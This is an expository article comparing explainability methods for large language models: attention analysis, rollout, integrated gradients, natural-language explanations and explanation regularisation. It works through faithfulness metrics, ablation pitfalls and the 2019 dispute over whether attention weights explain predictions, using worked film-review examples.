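# Attention analysis, integrated gradients, natural-language explanations and explanation regularisation: trade-offs in explaining large language models

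## The four methods and how they are judged

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that training adjusts and that people cannot interpret individually. Explainability research tries to work out why such a model gave a particular answer. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), users need explanations to decide how far to trust an output, and developers need them to find the biases and faults behind a bad one.

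Four common approaches are attention analysis, integrated gradients, natural-language explanations and explanation regularisation. The first three describe an existing model, while explanation regularisation is a training method that alters the model.

### Inside a transformer

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" has nine. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (512 of them in the original design). It adds a second list that encodes the token's position, because the rest of the model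 would otherwise ignore word order.

The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. Inside a head, every position yields three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it can draw on, and turns the results into attention weights:

weight of position *j* for position *i* = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

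Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and softmax turns any set of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The head's output at position *i* is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. If the weight of "acting" for "superb" is 0.6, the value at "acting" makes up 60% of that average. The layer adds the heads' combined output to what was already at the position, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After a few layers, the numbers at "superb" combine information from across the sentence, which complicates any attempt to infer the model's reasons from its attention weights.

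At the top of the stack, another softmax produces probabilities. In encoder models such as Google's BERT, each position can draw on the whole text, and developers usually add a small classification layer that outputs a probability for each label. In decoder-only models, such as the GPT and Llama families, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Users can ask such a model to classify a text. Suppose that the model, whichever kind it is, gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the film review.

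A gradient is a collection of slopes. If raising one number in the embedding of "superb" by 0.01 raises the probability of "positive" from 0.900 to 0.902, the slope for that number is 0.2. With nine tokens and 512 numbers each, there are 4,608 slopes, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) add up each token's slopes to get one score per token. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) first multiply each slope by the corresponding embedding number. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input token contributed to an output, and both methods produce gradient attributions.

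### Four ways to get at the reasons

**Attention analysis** uses the model's attention weights. The model computes them anyway, so the analyst only needs to save them and, typically, draw them as a heatmap. Choosing which weights to use is harder. The encoder half of the original transformer has six layers of eight heads, and a nine-token sentence produces 81 weights in each head, or 3,888 altogether. One head may link "superb" to "acting" while another spreads its weights evenly, so "the attention on *superb*" has no definite meaning until the analyst picks a head, a layer or some average.

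**Integrated gradients** addresses a weakness of the plain gradient, which covers only tiny changes around the actual input. Because a probability cannot rise above 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero once the model is nearly certain, even for the word that made it certain. Integrated gradients instead starts from a reference input, such as all-zero embeddings, moves in small steps towards the real review, and averages the gradients along the way. For the film review, it might give "superb" +0.45, "acting" +0.12 and "thin" −0.20. The scores depend on the reference input, and Zhao and colleagues report no settled criterion for choosing it.

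A user gets a **natural-language explanation** by asking the model for one. The model might write that strong praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot. It can also give a rationale, which is a set of input words marked as the reason for a label. Neither form requires access to the model's internals. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) warn that an explanation written after the answer is not a record of the computation that produced the answer, because training rewards likely text and nothing in the procedure checks the explanation against what happened inside the model. A chain of thought is slightly different because the model writes this reasoning before its answer. The reasoning is then part of the input when the model produces the answer, so it can change the answer.

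**Explanation regularisation** uses training reviews in which annotators have marked the words that justify each label, here perhaps "acting" and "superb". Training adds a penalty, on top of the usual one for wrong labels, whenever the model's attributions differ from these human rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to text classifiers of 2007, long before transformers. The result is a model with different parameters, which might now give the film review 0.93 or 0.70. The method doesn't produce an explanation, so anyone who wants to know why the new model gave 0.93 still has to run an attribution method on it or ask it for an explanation.

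So the question "is explanation regularisation faithful?" is not yet well formed. One can ask whether a given attribution method is more faithful on the retrained model than on the old one and, separately, whether the retrained model classifies better.

### Five criteria

The first criterion is scope. Zhao and colleagues separate local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern how the model works overall. The scores for the film review are local, so "superb" may count for a lot in this sentence but little in a sarcastic one. Analysts can move towards a global explanation by looking for patterns in attention across many texts. Explanation regularisation changes the whole model, although its penalty is based on attributions for single examples.

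The computation each method needs is easiest to count in passes through the network. Measuring each word's importance by leaving it out takes *n* forward passes for a sentence of *n* words, as Feng and colleagues point out, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients repeats that pair at every step of its path. To compare methods fairly, Hase and colleagues typically capped each explanation at 1,000 passes, because some popular methods can use hundreds or thousands. A written explanation takes roughly one forward pass per token that the model writes. Explanation regularisation requires annotators' time and computation during training, but predictions afterwards take the same amount of computation as before.

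Explanations are also judged by their sensitivity to noise. An explanation that changes completely when someone alters an unimportant word is hard to use. Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question about a free advertisement, which they had given to a question-answering model. In a single step, "advertisement" went from the most important remaining word to the least. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, state the assumption behind this criterion, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, an explanation method that gives very different explanations for near-identical inputs and outputs is unfaithful. But neural networks are sometimes erratic, so the assumption can fail and an unstable explanation may be accurate. Text is also poorly suited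 to the test, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. For natural-language explanations, the wording of the request can also affect the result.

Effect on task performance is the change in the model's accuracy, both in-domain (on test data from the same source as the training data) and out-of-domain (on data from a different source). Reading attention weights, computing integrated gradients, or asking for reasons after the model has answered does not change its answers. A chain of thought and explanation regularisation can each raise or lower accuracy.

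The remaining criterion, faithfulness, is the one that causes most of the trouble.

### Faithfulness is not plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible when it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a model learned to rely on the word "but" because most training reviews containing it happened to be positive. Readers would accept an explanation that highlights "superb" and reject the faithful one, which highlights "but".

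They worry most about people who act on explanations. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case. They also argue against testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people perform better. Their example is an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their results would improve even though the highlights were deliberately unfaithful.

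From this they conclude that measures of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, because someone who could judge that would already understand the model. The measures should not rely on correct labels either, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is on a given model and task, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing.

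Plausibility is fairly easy to measure when human rationales are available. If people marked "acting" and "superb" and an attribution method ranks "superb" and "thin" highest, the two sets share one of three distinct words, so their intersection-over-union is 1/3. Another common score, F1, combines the share of the method's top-ranked words that people also marked with the share of people's marked words that the method also ranked highest. Both shares are 1/2 here, so F1 is also 1/2.

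High agreement with human rationales seems to be no guide to faithfulness. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the two properties for three language models on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators had marked the decisive words. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model. About 400 examples per model should be enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 or more, but a weaker link remains possible, and this is only one task. Still, the result is a reason to doubt human agreement as a stand-in for faithfulness. This is especially relevant to explanation regularisation, which trains models directly to agree with human rationales. Higher agreement after training shows that the training worked as designed, but not that the attributions have become more faithful.

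### Three ways to score faithfulness

Nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check explanations against, so most tests rely on ablation, which means removing, masking or replacing some tokens and seeing how the output changes. DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark, which combines seven datasets with human rationales, defined two scores that researchers still use. Both start from the model's probability for its original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

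**Comprehensiveness** = probability on the full text − probability with the rationale removed

**Sufficiency** = probability on the full text − probability on the rationale alone

Suppose a model gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a score of 0.90 for "positive", and an explanation picks out "acting" and "superb". Without those two words, the score falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With only those two words, the score is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

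A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the chosen words hurts the prediction. Its sufficiency score should be low, despite the name, because a low score means that the chosen words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Comprehensiveness is negative if removing the words makes the model more confident. The two scores can also disagree. If a longer review praised the acting twice, one of the two phrases might produce nearly the same prediction alone and so do well on sufficiency, but it would do poorly on comprehensiveness because the other phrase would remain after it was removed.

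Attribution methods score every token, so someone must decide how many tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many tokens as people marked on average in the dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

The **flip rate** is a cruder measure. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, mask the words an explanation picks out and count how often the predicted label changes. If masking changes 70 predictions out of 200, the flip rate is 35%. A higher rate suggests a more faithful explanation. The film review would count as a flip because its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and the label turns negative. A fall from 0.99 to 0.55 would not count, although the words clearly mattered. The flip rate needs only the model's labels, so it can be used when the probabilities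 are unavailable.

### Why ablation can mislead

No reviewer would write "The plot is thin but the is", and the model's training data probably contained little or nothing like it. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The model's response to them may have little to do with how it handles real reviews.

The clearest measurement of the problem comes from images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90% of each picture in a standard dataset. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact pictures to 0.5% on the blanked ones. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on the blanked pictures, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed had therefore survived, so the original drop must have come largely from the unfamiliar input. These numbers should not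 be applied to text, because neighbouring pixels repeat each other more than neighbouring words do, but tests on text have the same difficulty separating the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input.

Retraining does not fully solve the problem, because the retrained network is a different model from the one that needed explaining. Hase and colleagues accept that, for a single trained model, replacing the words caused the drop in confidence. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the model has learned nothing relevant about inputs unlike any in training. Its output on those inputs depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Their example is a classifier trained on single words. Masking the word turns every input into the same mask symbol, which never appeared in training, yet every importance score depends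 on the model's arbitrary response to that symbol.

Their remedy is to include texts with most of the words removed in the original training, so that ablated inputs resemble what the model was trained on. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they ran a random search for the words with the best sufficiency. It reached −1.54 for ordinary models and 15.38 for the specially trained ones, on a scale where 100 is full confidence and lower is better. The ordinary models therefore looked almost perfectly explained, but much of that seems to have been an artefact of the unfamiliar inputs.

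The error can also run the other way. Feng and colleagues took the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", which a model had answered correctly from a paragraph of text, and repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the answer stayed the same. Only the word "did" was left. The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than a perfect score of 0. People performed far worse on questions shortened this way than on the originals.

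The way words are removed also affects the result. A tester can delete them, replace them with a mask symbol, set their embeddings to zero or block attention to them. When Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words in different ways, zeroing the embeddings lowered one BERT model's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using mask symbols did. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations now replace tokens instead of deleting them, which at least keeps the text the same length. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a gentler test that randomly keeps or zeroes each embedding, with the odds set by its attribution score. They found that this test introduces a new bias, because methods with higher average scores keep more of the text and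 can look better for that reason alone.

Basu and Chakraborty accept that every kind of removal produces inputs the model never trained on, and they recommend using more than one kind. They also add a control that requires only extra computation, repeating each test with the same number of randomly chosen words removed. If dropping "acting" and "superb" lowers the probability by 0.60 and dropping two random words lowers it by 0.55, then nearly all of the apparent faithfulness comes from damage that removing any two words would cause.

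## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

Within a single head, an attention weight is the share that one position has in a weighted average. Researchers disagree about whether it also measures how much a word mattered to the prediction. The best-known exchange took place in 2019 and concerned models much simpler than today's.

### One head, three tokens

A head divides each query–key product by √*d*, applies softmax to get the weights, and then uses them to average the values:

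output at position *i* = sum over *j* of (weight of *j* for *i*) × *v*ⱼ

Suppose an attention head processes the three tokens "acting is superb", and its queries and keys have four numbers each, so √*d* is 2. If the dot products of the query at "superb" with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2, dividing by 2 gives 2, 0 and 1. Softmax raises *e* to each of these (7.39, 1.00 and 2.72) and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A heatmap of these weights would make "acting" look like the most important word.

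But the heatmap leaves out the values. For simplicity, suppose each value is a single number: 0.1 for "acting", 0.2 for "is" and 2.0 for "superb". Multiplied by their attention weights, they contribute 0.067, 0.018 and 0.489 to the output, which totals 0.574. "Superb" has 24% of the weight but contributes 85% of the output. If all three values were 0.574, any set of attention weights would produce the same output.

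### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas mainly on BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text one token at a time, once forwards and once backwards. These networks produce a list of numbers for each token that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these lists, which is used to make the prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions and comparing pairs of sentences.

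They first compared how attention weights and gradients ranked words, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, so the two rankings put roughly 68% of word pairs in the same order. It was 0.20 for questions about CNN articles and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Replacing gradients with the effect of leaving out each word in turn gave similar results, with an average of about 0.30 on IMDb.

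A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but they also tested a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. With that model, agreement with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65, although the reviews contained just as many irrelevant words. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the lower agreement, because it lets every word influence the representation at every position, while the heatmap still assigns each weight to one word.

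Next they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical sets of weights to about 0.69, and the search often came close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases.

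Discharge summaries in which the model found signs of diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights did change these predictions, probably because a few words in such a summary are close to decisive.

These experiments show that different attention heatmaps are often compatible with the same prediction. They do not show that a trained model would ever produce the alternative weights, and Jain and Wallace concede that the model's attention layer might make them very unlikely.

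### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argue that a model learns its attention layer together with all its other parameters, so weights that someone inserts by hand are not that model's weights. Searching separately for each text also allows a very wide choice of weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces their weighted average to one number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave the right result. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

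Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of BiLSTM as Jain and Wallace on six of the two-way classification tasks. They first forced the model to weight all positions equally. F1, a measure of classification performance, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on business versus world news and from 0.942 to 0.934 on hockey versus baseball, but it fell further on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Some of the evidence that shuffling the weights is harmless therefore came from tasks where the weights hardly mattered. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. Attention varied a good deal among these ordinary models on discharge summaries without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

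Then they built a fairer adversary. Instead of altering weights text by text, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. It minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. On each of the four remaining tasks they obtained a model with an average divergence above 0.4 and no meaningful loss in F1. So alternative explanations do exist even under their stricter rules, although the text-by-text search had exaggerated how far apart the weights could get.

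Their last test used a small network that processes each word independently of its neighbours and takes its attention weights from an outside source. If those weights mark important words, the network should classify better. The table gives its F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences (SST) | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
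| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary model's weights clearly hold information about which words matter, since a quite different network can use them. The adversary's weights did better than equal weights on the two medical tasks but much worse on both sets of film reviews. Yet the adversarial model itself reached an F1 of 0.905 on IMDb, as good as the ordinary model. Two models can therefore classify equally well when only one has attention that points to useful words, and an analyst cannot tell from a single heatmap which kind of model produced it.

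Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. If a plausible explanation is enough, neither set of results rules out attention. They regard their own adversarial models as a reason to be cautious about attention if the goal is the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

### Removing the highest-weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied an easier test that ignored everything before the attention layer and checked only whether the items with high weights affect the computation after it. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted product, restaurant and film reviews by rating, and questions by topic.

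Removing the top-weighted item usually affected the prediction more than removing a random one, but often neither had much effect. In models whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences, typically ten or fewer, neither removal changed the label in 84% to 90% of the test texts. Only 8% to 12% changed label when the top-weighted sentence was removed but not when a random one was. Some of this is due to redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

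Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the model's label changed. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. Removing items in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than removing them at random, but more than ordering them by gradient, meaning how steeply the model's decision changed with each weight. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before attention), the gradient ordering was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ordering was. When Serrano and Smith took the encoder out, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

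Jain and Wallace's simple model had shown the same pattern. Attention weights are a reasonable guide to the words when each position still mainly represents its own word, but they become less reliable as the model mixes words. This is a problem for using attention to explain transformers, which mix words in every layer.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Modern language models have many layers, each with many heads, and usually generate text instead of choosing among a few labels. The 2019 results are therefore indirect evidence about them. Still, there are three reasons to distrust raw weights in a current model.

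Attention weights leave out the values, as in the three-token example. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the average weight on the forbidden word inside the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. Attention was practically the same whether the instruction worked or failed, so something these weights do not capture must have caused the failures. A few heads may have behaved differently, with the difference hidden by averaging over heads.

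Another problem is that early tokens receive attention weight for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In a decoder-only model, every position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. If a head spread its weights evenly over the tokens available to it at each position, the first token in the nine-token film review, "The", would receive an average weight of 0.31 and the last, "superb", only 0.01.

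Trained models often put very large attention weights on the first token or another early one, whatever word it is. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, putting most of the weight there almost turns the head off. If a film review began with "The", an analyst who took these weights at face value would conclude that the model based its prediction mostly on that word.

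The third reason is mixing across layers, for which researchers have proposed a partial correction.

### Attention rollout

By the second layer of a transformer, each word's position also contains information from other words, which the first layer added. An attention weight on that position is therefore partly a weight on those other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens.

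The method first averages the heads in each layer, which leaves one table of weights *W* per layer. It then allows for the residual connection, meaning that a layer adds its output to what was already at each position instead of replacing it. Ignoring the values, the new content is the old content plus *W* times the old content, or (*W* + *I*) times the old content, where *I* is the table that links every position only to itself. Halving this makes each row add up to 1 again:

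*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

Finally, rollout multiplies the tables *A* of all the layers together. This amounts to multiplying the weights along each path from a late position back to an input token, then adding up the products.

Here are two invented encoder layers for "acting is superb". Each cell shows the raw weight, then the weight after the residual adjustment.

| Position doing the averaging | "acting" | "is" | "superb" |
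|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "acting" | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "is" | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.55 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "superb" | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.40 → 0.70 |
| Layer 2, "superb" | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.60 |

The raw weights in layer 2 suggest that "is" matters most to the position of "superb". Rollout gives "acting" a score of 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.320. The same calculation gives 0.235 for "is" and 0.445 for "superb", so "is" falls from first place to last.

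Abnar and Zuidema tried this on a six-layer transformer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word symbol and recorded the change in the model's probability. Over 2,000 sentences, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw weights in the final layer and 0.71 with the rollout scores. Rollout improved the correlation with gradients less, from 0.46 to 0.54, and the improvement was negligible on a small BERT-type model that classifies film reviews, from 0.09 to 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema also tested attention flow, which treats weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each input token to the final layer. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better, but doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation it needs by 16,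 compared with 4 for rollout.

Rollout still leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks, and it assumes an equal split between old and new content. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout also compounds the bias towards early tokens in decoder-only models. With evenly spread weights and no residual connections, the first of nine tokens gets 0.11 of the last position's weight after one layer and 0.31 after two. They recommend correcting for the number of positions each position can draw on before using rollout on these models.

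### Heads with a stable job

Attention can also support the global claim that a particular head performs the same function across many texts. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) scored each head in a transformer by its contribution to the output and concluded that a few specialised heads contributed most, while many others were dispensable. Later researchers identified retrieval heads, which copy information from a supplied text into the answer.

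Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give a possible example of such a head. They gave the small language model Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that his three field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 put high weights on exactly these three numbers in the report, while head 22 in layer 6 put its weight on seemingly unrelated words.

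A match in one passage could be a coincidence, so the natural next step is to count how often, across several hundred passages, the head's largest weight falls on the token the model is about to write. A high count would show that the head reliably tracks the copied word, but not that it does the copying.

To check this, the analyst can switch the head off by setting its output to zero, then run the model again with nothing else changed. If the head copies from the passage, the probability of "21" should fall, as should the probabilities of other copied answers. Performance should fall much less on questions the model can answer without a passage. The analyst also needs to switch off randomly chosen heads in the same layers for comparison, since any damage to a network may lower its accuracy.

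This test also has weaknesses. If setting a head's output to zero doesn't change the prediction, another head may have been doing the same job. Zero may also be an unusual input for later layers, as a sentence with missing words is for the whole model, so some analysts substitute the head's average output over many texts. The test is still much stronger than looking at heatmaps because it intervenes in the model actually in use.

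### Learning which heads to trust

If some heads reflect what the model uses and others do not, averaging them all wastes information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that plain averages give good attributions for some models and very poor ones for others. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head:

score of a token = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head) × (attention weight on the token)

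To find the coefficients, they made 32 altered versions of each of 2,000 training examples, blocking attention to a random subset of the tokens, half of them on average. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the model's original answer would change. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even if the software must recompute the attention weights because it has not saved them. Repeating ablations for each new answer needs at least 32 forward passes for similar quality, so learning the coefficients saves computation overall after roughly 2,000 explanations.

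On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, AT2 consistently beat both gradients and averaged attention. It was about as accurate as methods that ran many ablations for each answer. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the target task, which suggests that the same heads are useful across tasks.

AT2 was both trained and evaluated using ablation, which gave it an advantage over methods that were not trained on ablation data. HotpotQA provides a more independent test. Each of its questions comes with several passages, most of them irrelevant. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest, the model's answers improved more than when they chose passages by averaged attention.

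### Adding gradients and relevance

Another group of methods recovers the information that raw weights omit. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's score for its output and works backwards, dividing that score among the neurons of each layer in turn. The shares in every layer must add up to the original score (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). In the three-token example, if one treats the attention weights as fixed, the output of 0.574 splits into 0.067 for "acting", 0.018 for "is" and 0.489 for "superb".

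Early versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers covered only part of the network. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) scored each head using relevance and gradients, then combined the scores across layers. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended LRP's backward rules to the attention layers themselves, using about as much computation as a single backward pass. They found the method more faithful than the alternatives in tests on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5. *Revisiting LRP* argues that relevance methods for transformers assign no relevance to the numbers that encode a token's position. As a result, the relevance scores no longer add up to the correct total, and the explanation misses whatever depended on word order.

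In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) multiply each token's attention weight by its value and by the gradient of the next token's score with respect to the attention layer's output. They add the products over all the numbers in the value list and discard negative totals. Instead of applying the softmax, they rescale the query–key products to between 0 and 1, so that one strong match does not push every other token close to zero. In the three-token example, the query–key products of 4, 0 and 2 become 1, 0 and 0.5. With a gradient of 1, "superb" scores 1.0 and "acting" 0.1, the reverse of their order on the heatmap.

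An explanation takes 0.32 seconds per IMDb review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.31 for reading raw attention and 6.45 for integrated gradients. Huang and Chan compare faithfulness with their test that randomly keeps or zeroes embeddings, adjusted so that every method keeps the same share of the text on average. The table shows averages over five datasets. Higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness here, whereas lower is better for the original sufficiency score. Comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because they divide it by the effect of zeroing the whole text.

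| Method | Llama 8B: sufficiency / comprehensiveness | Mistral 7B: sufficiency / comprehensiveness | Llama 70B: sufficiency / comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.278 / 0.430 | 0.307 / 0.354 | 0.619 / 0.416 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 / 0.872 | 0.310 / 0.373 | 0.601 / 0.366 |
| Random scores | 0.379 / 1.078 | 0.333 / 0.548 | 0.510 / 0.377 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 / 1.115 | 0.383 / 0.491 | 0.593 / 0.420 |

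Grad-ELLM scores clearly better than raw attention on the two smaller models. On the 70-billion-parameter model, raw attention scores better on sufficiency and almost the same on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose how many layers to combine for each dataset and model, which favours their method.

On both smaller models, random scores beat raw attention on both measures, and on Mistral they also beat Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies on so much of the text that damaging it at random is unusually effective.

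But the ranking changes with the test. When they removed the highest-scoring tokens in steps of 5% and counted changed labels, raw attention did better than random scores on both small models, and better than Grad-ELLM in its standard form. They also ran a version of the embedding test in which they reused the intact text's attention weights for the altered text, so that zeroing a word could not redirect attention. Raw attention had an average sufficiency of 0.569 on Llama 8B, against 0.482 for random scores, though several gradient methods did slightly better.

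## Integrated gradients tested on six language models

Integrated gradients (IG) uses only the model's output and its gradients, not its attention weights. Its mathematical justification is unusually strong, but it scored below random numbers on both of the smaller models in Huang and Chan's comparison. In a wider benchmark from 2026, a gradient method that needs much less computation usually did as well or better.

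### The formula and its axioms

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) doubted that experiments could identify a good attribution method. A poor result might come from the attribution method, odd behaviour by the model or the unfamiliar inputs that ablation creates, and they could not think of a test that separates these causes. So they started from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have.

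The first is sensitivity. If an input and the reference input differ in a single feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The second is implementation invariance. Two networks that produce equal outputs for every input must get the same attributions, even if their implementations differ. The plain gradient violates sensitivity. Layer-wise relevance propagation, in the version they examined, violates implementation invariance because its backward rules depend on how a network's calculations are arranged.

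Integrated gradients satisfies both. For input number *i*, with real input *x*, reference input *x*′ and model output *F*, the score is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real one. The integral is the average slope along the straight line between them, and the first factor is how much number *i* changes from the reference input to the real one. In a language model the inputs are embedding numbers, and analysts usually add up their scores to get one score per token.

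The method also satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). Suppose the model gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.90 for "positive" and gives the reference input 0.50. The scores must then total 0.40. If "superb" gets +0.45, "acting" +0.12 and "thin" −0.20, the scores for the other six tokens must total 0.03.

Completeness fixes only the total, so a method that gave the whole 0.40 to "The" would also be complete. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore needed further axioms to settle how to divide it. They argued that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original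 uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement results, each using a different set of axioms to single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

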